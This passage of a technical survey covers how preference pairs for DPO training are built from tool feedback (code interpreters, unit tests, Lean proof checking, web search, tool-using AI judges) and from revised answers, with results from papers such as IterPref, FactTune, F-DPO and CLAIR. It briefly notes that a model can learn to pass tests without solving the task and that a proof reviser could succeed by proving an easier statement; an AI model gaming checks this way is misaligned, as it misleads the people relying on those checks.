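ChatGPT gained 7.0 points on average with the interpreter's output and 5.5 without it, so the tool's feedback added only about 1.5. On factual questions, by contrast, most of the gain came from the search tool. The interpreter probably added less because the drafts were programs, so Python already did the arithmetic. Python computes `17 * 24` correctly, but it also runs `17 + 24` without an error when the problem calls for multiplication.

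An analysis of the errors supports this explanation. On the full GSM8k test set of 1,319 problems, the first program gave a wrong answer 363 times. Reasoning errors, such as misreading the question or leaving out a condition, caused 281 of these failures (77.4%). Another 61 programs produced an implausible result, such as an impossible negative quantity. Only 21 had syntax or runtime errors, which an interpreter reports directly. CRITIC corrected 57.4% of the implausible results, where the output itself suggests a mistake, but only 26.7% of the reasoning errors.

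Altogether it corrected 117 wrong programs and broke 41 that had been right. Gou and colleagues used 2023 models and made the corrections at answer time, without training on them. But the results suggest that if someone did train on such corrections without checking the final answers, about a quarter of the 158 pairs with one right and one wrong program would have their labels reversed.

### Tests, error messages and repaired programs

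Tests can catch set-up errors because the expected answer comes from outside the program. A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. In the pen example, a test might call the function with 17 boxes, 24 pens per box and a price of $1.35, and expect 550.80. The version that adds the boxes and pens instead of multiplying them returns 55.35 and fails. Both versions would pass a test with two boxes of two pens, since 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, so the labels are only as reliable as the tests. A model can also learn to pass tests without solving the task.

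To make a rewritten pair, a developer runs the failing program, gives the error message to a reviser, and repeats this until the program passes. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset this way in *IterPref*. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write programming tasks with solutions and tests. Only 36.7% of the first solutions passed. Five rounds of repair raised this to 67.5%, with little improvement after the third.

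The researchers discarded programs that passed immediately or never passed. They paired each of the others with a randomly chosen earlier version, then removed pairs that differed only in things like comments, formatting or variable names. This left 59,302 pairs. The failing programs weren't drafts from the models being trained, so both sides of every pair were off-policy.

Plain DPO on these pairs didn't help. DeepSeek-Coder-7B's average over nine benchmark scores stayed at 45.5%, and CodeQwen1.5-7B's fell from 49.3% to 47.0%. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of code that the two versions share. They changed the loss so that the whole repaired program still counts as chosen, but only the changed lines of the failing program count as rejected. If $D$ is the set of positions of the tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) in those lines, the rejected program's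 term $g_\theta(x,y_l)$ becomes

$$\tilde g_\theta(x,y_l) = \sum_{i \in D} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,i} \mid x, y_{l,<i})}$$

where $y_{l,i}$ is the $i$-th token and $y_{l,<i}$ is everything before it. In the pens program, training would push down the line with the plus sign and leave the rest of the failing program out of the loss. With this change, the averages rose to 48.8% and 52.5%.

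Much of the benefit may still come from imitating good programs. On four of the benchmark scores, CodeQwen averaged 77.7% before training, 80.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on the repaired programs alone, and 82.2% with the modified loss. Fine-tuning without rejected programs therefore produced about two-thirds of the improvement. GPT-4o wrote the original solutions, so the smaller model could have learned from GPT-4o's general coding style as well as from the repairs.

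### Choosing a passing program without rewriting

Many published systems for code preference data make ranked pairs by using tests to find one sampled program that passes and one that fails, without rewriting either.

In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected programming problems and tests from websites such as LeetCode and Codeforces, and sampled eight answers to each problem from the model they wanted to train. For each problem, they picked one passing and one failing answer at random, which gave about 3,000 pairs. A problem with eight failing answers yields no pair.

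DPO raised CodeQwen1.5-7B's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, from 82.9% to 87.8%. It raised DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's from 76.8% to 78.7% and CodeLlama-7B's from 39.0% to 42.7%. The researchers also tried fine-tuning on only the passing programs, which raised just one of the twelve scores they report and lowered nine, although they describe it as helpful. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, saw a gain from fine-tuning on repaired programs. One probable reason is that a model has less to learn from copying its own passing programs than from copying GPT-4o's.

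To test whether on-policy data matters, Miao and colleagues swapped two models' preference pairs, training CodeQwen on DeepSeek-Coder's programs and DeepSeek-Coder on CodeQwen's. CodeQwen scored 86.0% on HumanEval with the other model's pairs, compared with 87.8% with its own, and DeepSeek-Coder scored 77.4%, compared with 78.7%. On another benchmark, MBPP, DeepSeek-Coder rose from 74.3% to 76.5% with its own pairs but fell to 73.5% with CodeQwen's.

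Every comparison favoured on-policy pairs, but the HumanEval gaps were three problems for CodeQwen and two for DeepSeek-Coder. Swapping pairs between models probably changed the problems as well as the programs, because each model produces pairs only for problems it solves some of the time. The off-policy programs were also written entirely by another model. Rewritten pairs are less off-policy, since most of the corrected program may still be the trained model's own code.

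### Feedback on individual functions

A program can fail because of one bad line even when the rest is correct. In *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization*, Nechnech, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried to give credit for the correct parts. They used a 32-billion-parameter coding model to split known solutions to problems into several functions each, and kept the 5,018 solutions that still passed their original tests. The same model then wrote test inputs for each function, and the known solutions supplied the expected outputs.

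Next, the researchers removed the code inside the functions and had the model in training fill it back in, eight times per problem. They labeled each completed program by whether it passed the original tests. They also labeled each function separately, testing it inside the known correct solution so that mistakes in other functions couldn't make it fail.

The training method extends Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from individual answers marked good or bad and doesn't need pairs. It adds a second loss for the function labels to the usual loss for the whole program:

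$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{program}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{function}}$$

The function loss uses only the tokens of the function being evaluated, and its weight $\lambda$ is set to 1. The system labels and selects programs but doesn't rewrite them.

The baselines were the untrained model, DPO on passing and failing samples, KTO without function labels, and Target-DPO (the later name for the method in *IterPref*). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on the two hardest benchmarks.

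| Training | BigCodeBench Hard | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| DPO | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| Target-DPO | 10.8% | 11.2% |
| KTO | 11.5% | 11.6% |
| KTO with function labels from running code | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| KTO with function labels from an AI judge | 9.5% | 11.2% |

Nechnech and colleagues report relative improvements over the untrained model of up to 26.7% and 27.0% on these benchmarks, each equivalent to 2.7 percentage points. Across three training runs, the average advantage over ordinary KTO was about 1.5 points on BigCodeBench Hard and 1.4 on LiveCodeBench, and it appeared in every run. On the other five benchmark scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.2 points. The function labels seem to give a small but consistent improvement on hard problems.

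Target-DPO did much worse here than the original results suggest. Nechnech and colleagues used the original pairs but trained only a small set of added weights, at one-twentieth of the original learning rate, so this isn't a strict replication. Still, the large gains from repaired programs have yet to be independently confirmed.

Running the code is valuable because an AI judge couldn't reliably predict the result from reading it. GPT-5.4 mini read each short function and its tests, which gave it all the information it needed to predict whether the function would pass. It was right about 94.1% of failing functions but only 52.2% of passing ones, so it labeled nearly half of the correct code as failing. Training on its labels left the model with a lower score on BigCodeBench Hard than it had before training.

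Nechnech and colleagues also tested whether the labels identified the real faults. In failing programs with both good and bad functions, they replaced the bad ones with versions from the known solution. This fixed 74.9% of the programs. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions that had passed fixed 1.2%. The repaired programs would make natural rewritten pairs, since most of the draft is intact and only the faulty function changes, but the researchers used them only to validate the labels.

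They also repeated the on-policy comparison with the problems held fixed, training DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on programs from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. The score fell from 12.8% to 12.2% on BigCodeBench Hard and from 13.1% to 12.7% on LiveCodeBench, but rose from 79.9% to 80.5% on HumanEval. The results on the harder problems agree with Miao and colleagues, but the effect is small.

### Proof checkers

The same method works for mathematical proofs with Lean, a proof assistant. A person or model writes a proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean checks every step and returns an error message for any it rejects. An accepted proof establishes the theorem as stated, which is a stronger guarantee than passing tests that cover only the inputs someone thought to try. However, someone can still make a set-up error when translating an ordinary question into a formal statement.

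The reviser must also leave the theorem statement unchanged, or it could succeed by proving an easier one. The revision prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) keeps the text around the proof fixed. It also prioritizes early errors that could cause later ones, for much the same reason that the pens answer needed correcting from its first wrong step.

Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*, produced 260,125 failing proofs, each with Lean's error message and a working version. They altered 39,492 correct proofs, for instance by swapping a theorem for a similar one or having a language model rewrite a line, and kept the results that Lean rejected. Every failing proof therefore has a valid correction, but the failures didn't come from the model being trained and may not resemble its usual mistakes.

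Each failing proof and its original could serve as a preference pair. Wang and colleagues instead used supervised training to teach models to repair proofs. On 1,835 unseen failures, a 4-billion-parameter model repaired 1.1% in a single attempt before training and 27.4% after. A specialised 32-billion-parameter prover repaired 26.8% under the same conditions, though people normally use it with repeated attempts.

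A repair model of this kind could supply the corrected answers for rewritten pairs. In *Fix, Not Just Resample*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) tested Wang and colleagues' repair model inside a proof search, without further training. At each point in a proof, another model proposed several next steps. When Lean rejected a step, the repair model tried to fix the step using Lean's error message. With five proposals at each point and up to three repair attempts per step, the system proved 34.0% of 1,990 theorems, compared with 29.9% without repair. Most of the gain came from the first repair attempt.

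Repair also raised the average time per theorem from 116 to 237 seconds. With eight proposals and no repair, the search proved 34.8% of theorems in an average of 201 seconds, so sampling more steps was faster and slightly more successful than repair. Repair compared better when the search had only one proposal at each point, raising the success rate from 7.1% to 9.4% and adding only about three seconds. Deng and colleagues found that successful repairs mostly fixed shallow errors in carrying out a step and seldom fixed deeper ones such as type mismatches, where a step supplies the wrong kind of mathematical object.

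## Using the tool to choose between answers instead of rewriting one

In Deng and colleagues' proof search, sampling more steps worked slightly better than repairing the steps that failed. A developer making preference pairs can similarly sample ten biographies of Yo-Yo Ma and use a tool's scores to make ranked pairs from them, instead of correcting the Boston biography.

### FactTune

Tian and colleagues developed an early method of this kind, FactTune, in 2023. It scores each sampled answer with FActScore. GPT-3.5 extracts the claims, and a small Llama model fine-tuned for fact-checking compares them with the relevant Wikipedia article.

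They also built a version that uses no outside source. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. They group equivalent answers, take the share of answers in the largest group as the claim's score, and average the scores over all claims. The questions have to be precise because a vague one like "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would wrongly suggest uncertainty about his instrument.

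As defined, this second score measures how consistently the model gives the same answer but does not compare that answer with the claim. If 16 of the 20 answers give Paris as the birthplace, the birthplace claim scores 0.8 whether the biography says Paris or Boston.

FactTune then uses every pair of answers to the same prompt, except ties. With $m$ prompts, $n$ answers to each and $k$ ties, the number of pairs is

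$$m\binom{n}{2} - k$$

The biography training set had 296 people with ten biographies each, which gives up to 13,320 pairs. The medical training set had 150 conditions, with six questions per condition and six answers per question, which gives up to 13,500 pairs. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers before running DPO, then tested it on 59 other people and 50 other conditions. The table shows the average number of correct and wrong facts per answer for Llama-2-7B.

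| Version of Llama-2-7B | Biographies: correct | Wrong | Share correct | Medical: correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 74.8% | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuned on sampled answers | 12.19 | 5.19 | 70.1% | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5% |
| FactTune, confidence scores | 11.31 | 2.06 | 84.6% | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia scores | 17.06 | 2.00 | 89.5% | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3% |

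With Wikipedia scores, FactTune got 10.5% of facts wrong in biographies and 21.7% wrong on medical questions. Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences, got 25.2% and 36.4% wrong. But FactTune's biographies also had about two fewer correct facts each.

Relative to the fine-tuned model, confidence scores alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement that Wikipedia scores did in the share of correct facts in biographies, and about half in medical answers. But confidence scores slightly reduced the number of correct facts per biography, while Wikipedia scores raised it from 12.19 to 17.06.

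The scorer that labelled the pairs also graded the trained models, so Tian and colleagues had people check the Llama-1 version's answers against Wikipedia. On biographies, human-rated accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6%, about the same gain as on the automatic score. On medical questions, it rose by 17.6 points, less than the 27.2-point gain on the automatic score.

Training also changed the style. GPT-4 rated the FactTune answers as less conversational than the fine-tuned model's in 77.5% of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 65.6% of 32 for Llama-2. DPO can reinforce any difference between samples that tends to accompany the higher score. Length is a risk because a short answer has fewer chances to be wrong. For its DPO baseline, *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* picks the two answers out of eight with the largest gap in factuality, but only if their lengths differ by less than 10%.

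Ranked pairs aren't always on-policy either. Tian and colleagues describe sampling the answers in their datasets from Llama-1-7B, which would make the pairs off-policy for Llama-2. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sampled eight answers per question from models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest.

### AI judges with web search and code execution

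FactTune scores each answer on its own. A judge can instead compare two answers after seeing the tool results for both. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, by researchers at Cambridge and Apple, tested such a system in 2025.

The system begins with a routing step, in which a language model answers fixed questions about each response, such as whether running code might help check it. If neither response seems to need a tool, the system returns the verdict of an ordinary AI judge. If only one does, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

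There are three tools. The fact-checker verifies a response claim by claim, with up to three web searches per claim by default. The code checker uses OpenAI's code interpreter, which can write extra tests and run the program several times. The maths checker uses the same interpreter with a different prompt, because the general code checker did badly on maths in early trials. A language model then reads both responses and all the tool results, explains its reasoning and picks the better response.

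The researchers added these tools to several existing judges. One GPT-4o judge had a simple prompt asking for the better text. Another, ArenaHard, had detailed instructions and wrote its own answer before comparing the two texts. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the known correct label.

| Pairs | Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
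| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programs | GPT-3.5 | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programs | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH solutions | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75.4% | 92.8% |
| RewardMATH solutions | GPT-4o, ArenaHard | 87.9% | 92.6% |

Running code helped most. Each competition pair matched an existing correct solution with a failing program by GPT-4, and judges without tools preferred the failing program more than half the time. They may have favoured code in the style of GPT models. Running the programs removed most of that bias.

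On long factual answers, a better prompt helped nearly as much as the tools. The test had only 100 pairs, so the two-point gain for ArenaHard is about two pairs. The researchers had inserted one to three errors into each pair by hand. Human annotators agreed with the correct label 77% of the time, excluding pairs they called ties.

Tools did not always help. On 116 school maths problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, the systems with tools reached only about 56%, and ArenaHard without tools beat all of them. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4 judges already agreed with the labels more than 97% of the time, adding tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points. The researchers suspect that noise from the code checker caused the drop.

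On general chat and safety questions, agreement fell by less than 2 points. The drop was small largely because the system went back to the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time. In nine of the 30 remaining errors that the researchers examined, the system had used the wrong tool. For example, when a user made a harmful request, it sometimes fact-checked both answers and preferred the more accurate one to the refusal.

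Giving GPT-4o the same kinds of tools without the routing and tool-specific prompts brought no notable improvement, and the model often failed to return a verdict in the required format. Later work trains the judge to use tools. *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for code execution. Its training data combines human-labelled pairs with pairs whose answers a program has checked against known solutions or explicit instructions.

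### From better labels to a better model

The Cambridge and Apple researchers evaluated their labels but did not train a model on them. *Anyprefer* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does train a model on tool-assisted labels. It samples five answers from the model being trained, and GPT-4o, with help from tools, scores each from 1 to 10. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring becomes the rejected one.

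GPT-4o then rates the pair. A good rejected answer should stay on topic but be worse in one respect. If the chosen answer names Paris as the capital of France, for example, the prompt gives "London" as a good rejected answer and one that only calls France a European country as a bad one. When a pair scores too low, the system revises the instructions to both the model and the judge and tries again. After DPO on the accepted pairs, the improved model generates answers for another round.

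For text, the model being trained was Llama-2-7B-chat. The judge's two tools were the DuckDuckGo search engine and a reward model that scores general answer quality.

| Training | GSM8k | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 74.3% | 57.7% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o judge without tools | 30.1% | 78.2% | 62.4% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o judge with tools | 37.5% | 78.7% | 63.4% | 19.0% |
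| With tools and revised instructions | 38.1% | 80.3% | 64.7% | 19.3% |

(ARC contains school science questions. AlpacaEval uses an AI judge to compare answers with reference answers, and the win rates here adjust for length.)

The tools added 7.4 points in maths and 15 on AlpacaEval, but only 0.5 and 1.0 on the science questions. Search should help most with science, so most of the benefit probably came from the reward model, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test the two tools separately. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) also combines a reward model with checks of correctness and uses the result to build DPO pairs for another 7-billion-parameter model, Zephyr.

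More accurate labels do not always make the trained model much better. In *Anyprefer*'s image experiments, people checked 100 decisions the judge made with tools and revised instructions and 100 it made without them. The judge was right 89.6% of the time with them and 67.2% without, but the trained model's average benchmark score rose only from 67.9 to 69.6.

### F-DPO: reversing labels that favour the false answer

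Many developers already have large preference datasets whose labels favor fluent or confident answers. A fact-checker can correct those labels without sampling new answers or rewriting existing ones. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) call their version of this method F-DPO in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*.

Each answer gets a label $h$, which is 0 if it is factual and 1 if it contains a hallucination (a false claim presented as fact). Let $h_w$ be the label of the chosen answer, $h_l$ that of the rejected one, and $\Delta h = h_l - h_w$. If $\Delta h$ is $-1$, the chosen answer is false and the rejected one is true, so F-DPO swaps them. Afterwards $\Delta h$ is 1 when only the chosen answer is factual and 0 when both answers have the same label. The loss subtracts a margin in the first case:

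$$\ell_{\text{F-DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g_\theta(x,y_w) - g_\theta(x,y_l) - \lambda\,\Delta h\,]\big)$$

The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the updates starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the model learns to separate the answers. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the margin raises the starting weight to almost 1, and the weight drops to 0.5 only when the gap between the two $g_\theta$ terms reaches 100. In practice, pairs with one true and one false answer keep nearly their full weight throughout training.

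Chaduvula and colleagues began with about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a developer of reward models. They used GPT-4o-mini to label the answers as factual or not, and a language model to create extra false answers by inserting plausible errors into true ones. The final dataset had 45,000 pairs. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

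| Model | Untrained | DPO | DPO, labels swapped | Margin only | F-DPO (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 28.0% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 17.6% | 15.0% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.4% | 8.8% | 6.8% |

Ordinary DPO made four of the five models less factual. Swapping the labels roughly reversed the loss or did better, and the margin helped more than the swapping for every model except Gemma-2-9B. A sixth model, Gemma-2-2B, was slightly worse with F-DPO (11.6%) than before training (9.8%).

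GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training labels and the test scores without using search. The models may therefore have learned to match GPT-4o-mini's judgments, including its factual errors. Its ratings correlated at 0.8 with human ratings on a sample. TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, provides some independent evidence. Qwen2.5-14B scored 50.0% on it before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The loss does not depend on where the labels come from, so a search-based verifier could supply them instead.

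Swapping labels can't help when both answers are false, as they were in about 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs. Chaduvula and colleagues argue for keeping these pairs because models can still learn other qualities from them, but the results are mixed. Without them, Qwen2.5-14B's rate rose from 0.8% to 2.4%, while Qwen2-7B's fell from 8.2% to 6.2%. The average factuality score improved for four of the five models.

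### The limit set by sampling

The same problem affects fresh samples. If each sample answers a question correctly with probability $p$, then $n$ independent samples are all wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. For $p = 0.05$ and ten samples, this is $0.95^{10}$, or about 0.60. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires 59 samples.

A useful pair also needs a wrong answer to reject. For questions with a single right answer, the chance of getting both kinds is

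$$1 - (1-p)^n - p^n$$

If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a question correctly in one sample, the chance that ten samples include both a correct and an incorrect answer is about 0.40 when $p$ is 0.05, nearly 1 when $p$ is 0.5, and 0.40 again when $p$ is 0.95. Choosing between answers therefore produces most of its pairs from questions the model already gets right some of the time, and few from questions it almost always gets wrong.

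The 60% figure is also too high for a real set of questions. Suppose a model is right 5% of the time because it always answers 5% of the questions correctly and always gets the rest wrong. Then 95% of the questions yield no correct sample, however many the developer draws.

The problem is harder to notice in long answers, because their scores nearly always differ. If all ten biographies say Boston, FactTune still ranks them by their other claims, but the pairs contain no evidence about the birthplace. A long answer is also unlikely to get every detail right. If a biography needs five uncertain details and each is right half the time, independently of the others, one sample in 32 gets all five right, and a set of ten includes such a sample only 27% of the time. A reviser with good evidence can correct whichever details are wrong in a single draft.

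But the reviser's text is partly off-policy and may contain new errors, whereas choosing leaves the text as it was.

Neither approach clearly uses less compute. Choosing between answers avoids the rewriting calls but requires scoring many more answers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* used 32 H100 GPUs just to extract and verify claims during reinforcement learning, as many as it used to train the model.

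Kang and colleagues came closest to comparing the two approaches directly. They found that training on search-corrected biographies helped more than training on FactTune's ranked pairs, but the chosen answers in the two methods also differed in ways other than who selected or edited them.

### Mixed designs

Some systems take only the rejected answer from the model and get the chosen answer from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues did this for medical images, using reference answers as the chosen ones because they found that current medical models could not write good enough answers. On yes/no questions about radiology images, the trained model's accuracy rose from 63.6% to 72.1%.

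The comparisons in *Anyprefer* suggest that a correct outside answer is not enough. In one baseline, Llama-2 judged its own samples without tools and reached 23.2% on GSM8k. Using the known correct solutions as the chosen answers raised this to 27.2%, well short of the 38.1% from *Anyprefer*'s ranked samples. On the science questions, it changed scores by less than a point in either direction. Inserting the right answer was clearly not the best use of the data, but the two methods used different judges, so this isn't a clean test of on-policy text.

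*DPO Learning with LLMs-Judge Signal for Computer Use Agents* (2025) tries both kinds of pair for a model that operates a computer's graphical interface. The model proposes ten next actions, and GPT-4o scores them without tools. One dataset pairs every proposal that scores below 80 with the correct action, and the other pairs proposals with each other. FenCE, the verifier built by Xie and colleagues, ranks drafts and their corrections together, which allows a wider mixture of pairs.

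*EAVer* comes closer to rewriting. To train its fact-checking model, it takes one record of the model's claims, searches, evidence and notes, and changes only the wrong verdicts, whereas two separate samples would also differ in their searches, documents and length. The dataset includes corrections in both directions, so a model can't fit the dataset by calling every claim unsupported. Verdicts are easy to correct because there are so few to choose from, while correcting a birthplace takes a search that finds the right city.

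These designs suggest using a correct sample where one exists and rewriting only when every sample fails. That would keep most of the data on-policy and still cover questions where no sample is correct. None of the studies described here tests this approach.

### What developers report about their own training data

Developers have confirmed in published accounts that they use AI judges with search, but have written little about rewriting. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how the developer of F-DPO's source data used language models to label preference pairs for a later set of reward models. The developer mostly used ordinary chat models in the early stages. For harder tasks in the final stage, it added Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4, all with search, as well as Deep Research. Each model received a description of the task, guidelines, up to eight labelled examples and the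 pair to judge. Human annotators followed the same guidelines, which also covered web search and the use of language models.

Here the models chose between answers on a large scale by labelling existing pairs. Reward models trained on those labels can score answers without running a search.

xAI gives a vaguer account of Grok 4.1, which it rolled out in November 2025. To improve the model's style, personality, helpfulness and alignment, it used reasoning models as reward models to "autonomously evaluate and iterate on responses at scale". It calls these models "agentic", which usually implies that they can use tools, but doesn't say which tools they had. "Iterate" could mean that they rewrote answers, or that they scored successive rounds of new ones.

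## How close the corrected answer should stay to the original

A reviser given evidence that Yo-Yo Ma was born in Paris can change one word of the draft or write a new biography with the right city. Both versions would be valid chosen answers, but a model could learn different things from them. When only the city differs from the draft, the preference label can reflect little besides the corrected birthplace. If the new biography is also longer and better organised, DPO can reinforce those qualities too.

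Translators routinely make such pairs when they correct machine translations before publication. Berger, Exel and colleagues (2024), in *Post-edits Are Preferences Too*, argue that these corrections are reliable preferences because an editor starts from the machine's version and changes it only to improve it. An annotator comparing two finished translations may instead have to weigh fluency in one against accuracy in the other.

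### CLAIR: revisions compared with fresh answers

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested small edits with a method called Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, answered 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. GPT-4-turbo then revised each answer, with instructions to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging. GPT-4-turbo had no search engine, calculator or code interpreter, so the experiment did not test tool-assisted correction.

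The researchers built three other datasets from the same prompts. The table shows who wrote each answer in the pairs and how similar the two answers were. Shared tokens are the tokens that appear in both answers, as a share of those that appear in either. Character edits are the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other.

| Dataset | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Shared tokens | Character edits |
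|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | GPT-4-turbo's revision of the draft | Llama's draft | 43% | 1,108 |
| On-policy judge | Better of two Llama answers | Worse of the two | 39% | 1,258 |
| Off-policy judge | Better of two answers by other models | Worse of the two | 18% | 1,203 |
| Stronger Preferred | GPT-4-turbo's own answer | Llama's draft | 24% | 1,607 |

The on-policy dataset shows the effect of choosing between answers without rewriting them, and the off-policy dataset shows the effect of using answers that don't come from Llama. Stronger Preferred controls for GPT-4-turbo's ability, because GPT-4-turbo writes the chosen answers, as in CLAIR, but doesn't start from the draft.

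CLAIR's pairs are the most similar, but only slightly more similar than two samples from Llama. They are also far from minimal. For comparison, changing Boston to Paris takes only six character edits. In one published example, Llama counts two Paris restaurants in a table, and GPT-4-turbo corrects the number to three. The revision also adds a remark, unrelated to the error, about Paris's status as a culinary capital.

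Before this training, Llama scored 41.45% on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the model for 18 passes over each dataset and tested it after every pass. The next table gives the best and average change, in percentage points, for DPO and APO-zero, a loss from the same paper.

| Dataset | DPO, best | DPO, average | APO-zero, best | APO-zero, average |
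|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | −1.68 | +7.65 | +2.93 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +0.56 | +4.65 | +0.02 |
| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | −0.74 | +0.80 | −1.99 |
| Stronger Preferred | −5.00 | −6.94 | −1.70 | −2.72 |

The 7.65-point gain closed 45% of the gap between Llama and GPT-4-turbo. But it came from the best of 18 checkpoints, which the researchers picked using the benchmark scores themselves. On a later version of MixEval-Hard with different questions, CLAIR with APO-zero gained 5.95 points at best and 4.39 on average. The highest average gain from Llama's own ranked answers was 3.06 points, with a different loss function. Revision still did better on MixEval-Hard, but the ranked answers did better on a second benchmark, AlpacaEval.

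The comparison with Stronger Preferred is the best evidence for staying close to the draft. GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen answers in both datasets, yet pairing its fresh answers with the drafts made Llama worse with either loss. Fine-tuning Llama on the same fresh answers without the drafts raised its score by up to 2.45 points, so the answers were good enough to learn from. The harm came from contrasting them with drafts that differed in too many ways.

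Plain DPO's results on close revisions look erratic rather than reliably poor. It did badly on the CLAIR pairs in the table, but on the later version of the benchmark it gained 5.05 points at best and 2.77 on average.

### Traces of the reviser

A reviser can leave its own habits, such as adding qualifications or spelling out full names, in every text it edits. Those habits then appear in all the chosen answers and none of the drafts, so the model can reduce its loss by learning them.

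Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, faced this problem when building a benchmark for fact-checking systems. Professional fact-checkers mostly review false or misleading claims, and only about 0.3% of their published reviews cover claims that are sound as presented. To balance the benchmark, they had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correct about 32,000 bad claims, using a summary of the fact-checkers' reasons. Nearly every sound claim was then a machine correction, so a system could have learned to recognize those corrections instead of checking facts.

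To avoid such stylistic shortcuts, they had other models judge whether each corrected claim was relevant, not overly specific and worth sharing, as a real claim would be. This check excluded 7,300 of them, or 23.1%. A claim could also fail for being uninteresting, so the figure doesn't measure how many corrections a reader could recognise by style. Rothermel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the remaining corrections are wordy or unnatural. The systems they tested did not do noticeably better on corrected claims, but the researchers warn that fine-tuning might still exploit the difference, and DPO is a form of fine-tuning.

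In the CLAIR results, the effect of revision is easiest to see in answer length. DPO on GPT-4-turbo's revisions lengthened Llama's answers by 966 characters on average, while DPO on pairs of Llama's own answers lengthened them by 341. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest instructing the reviser not to lengthen the text. For factual corrections, a developer could also reject any edit outside the sentences that contain a refuted claim.

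### What DPO does with the text that both answers share

Small edits reduce these side effects, but they create a difficulty in the loss itself. A language model gives a whole answer a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. The term $g_\theta$ from the DPO loss, which records how training has changed an answer's log-probability, is therefore a sum over tokens:

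$$g_\theta(x,y) = \sum_{i} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

Take a draft that says Yo-Yo Ma "was born in Boston in 1955" and a correction that changes only the city. For simplicity, treat each word as one token. Let $c$ stand for the prompt and everything before the city, and let $s_1, s_2, \dots$ be the words after it. Every term before the city is the same in both answers, so those terms cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. Writing $\rho(a \mid b)$ for $\log[\pi_\theta(a \mid b)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid b)]$, what remains is

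$$\underbrace{\rho(\text{Paris} \mid c) - \rho(\text{Boston} \mid c)}_{\text{the edit}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_j \big[\rho(s_j \mid c, \text{Paris}, s_{<j}) - \rho(s_j \mid c, \text{Boston}, s_{<j})\big]}_{\text{shared text after the edit}}$$

The loss gives no direct signal about the opening, which is reasonable because the reviser didn't change it. The words after the city are identical in both answers, but they don't cancel because they follow different cities. DPO raises the probability of "in 1955" after Paris and lowers it after Boston, with equal weight, even though the year is right in both cases.

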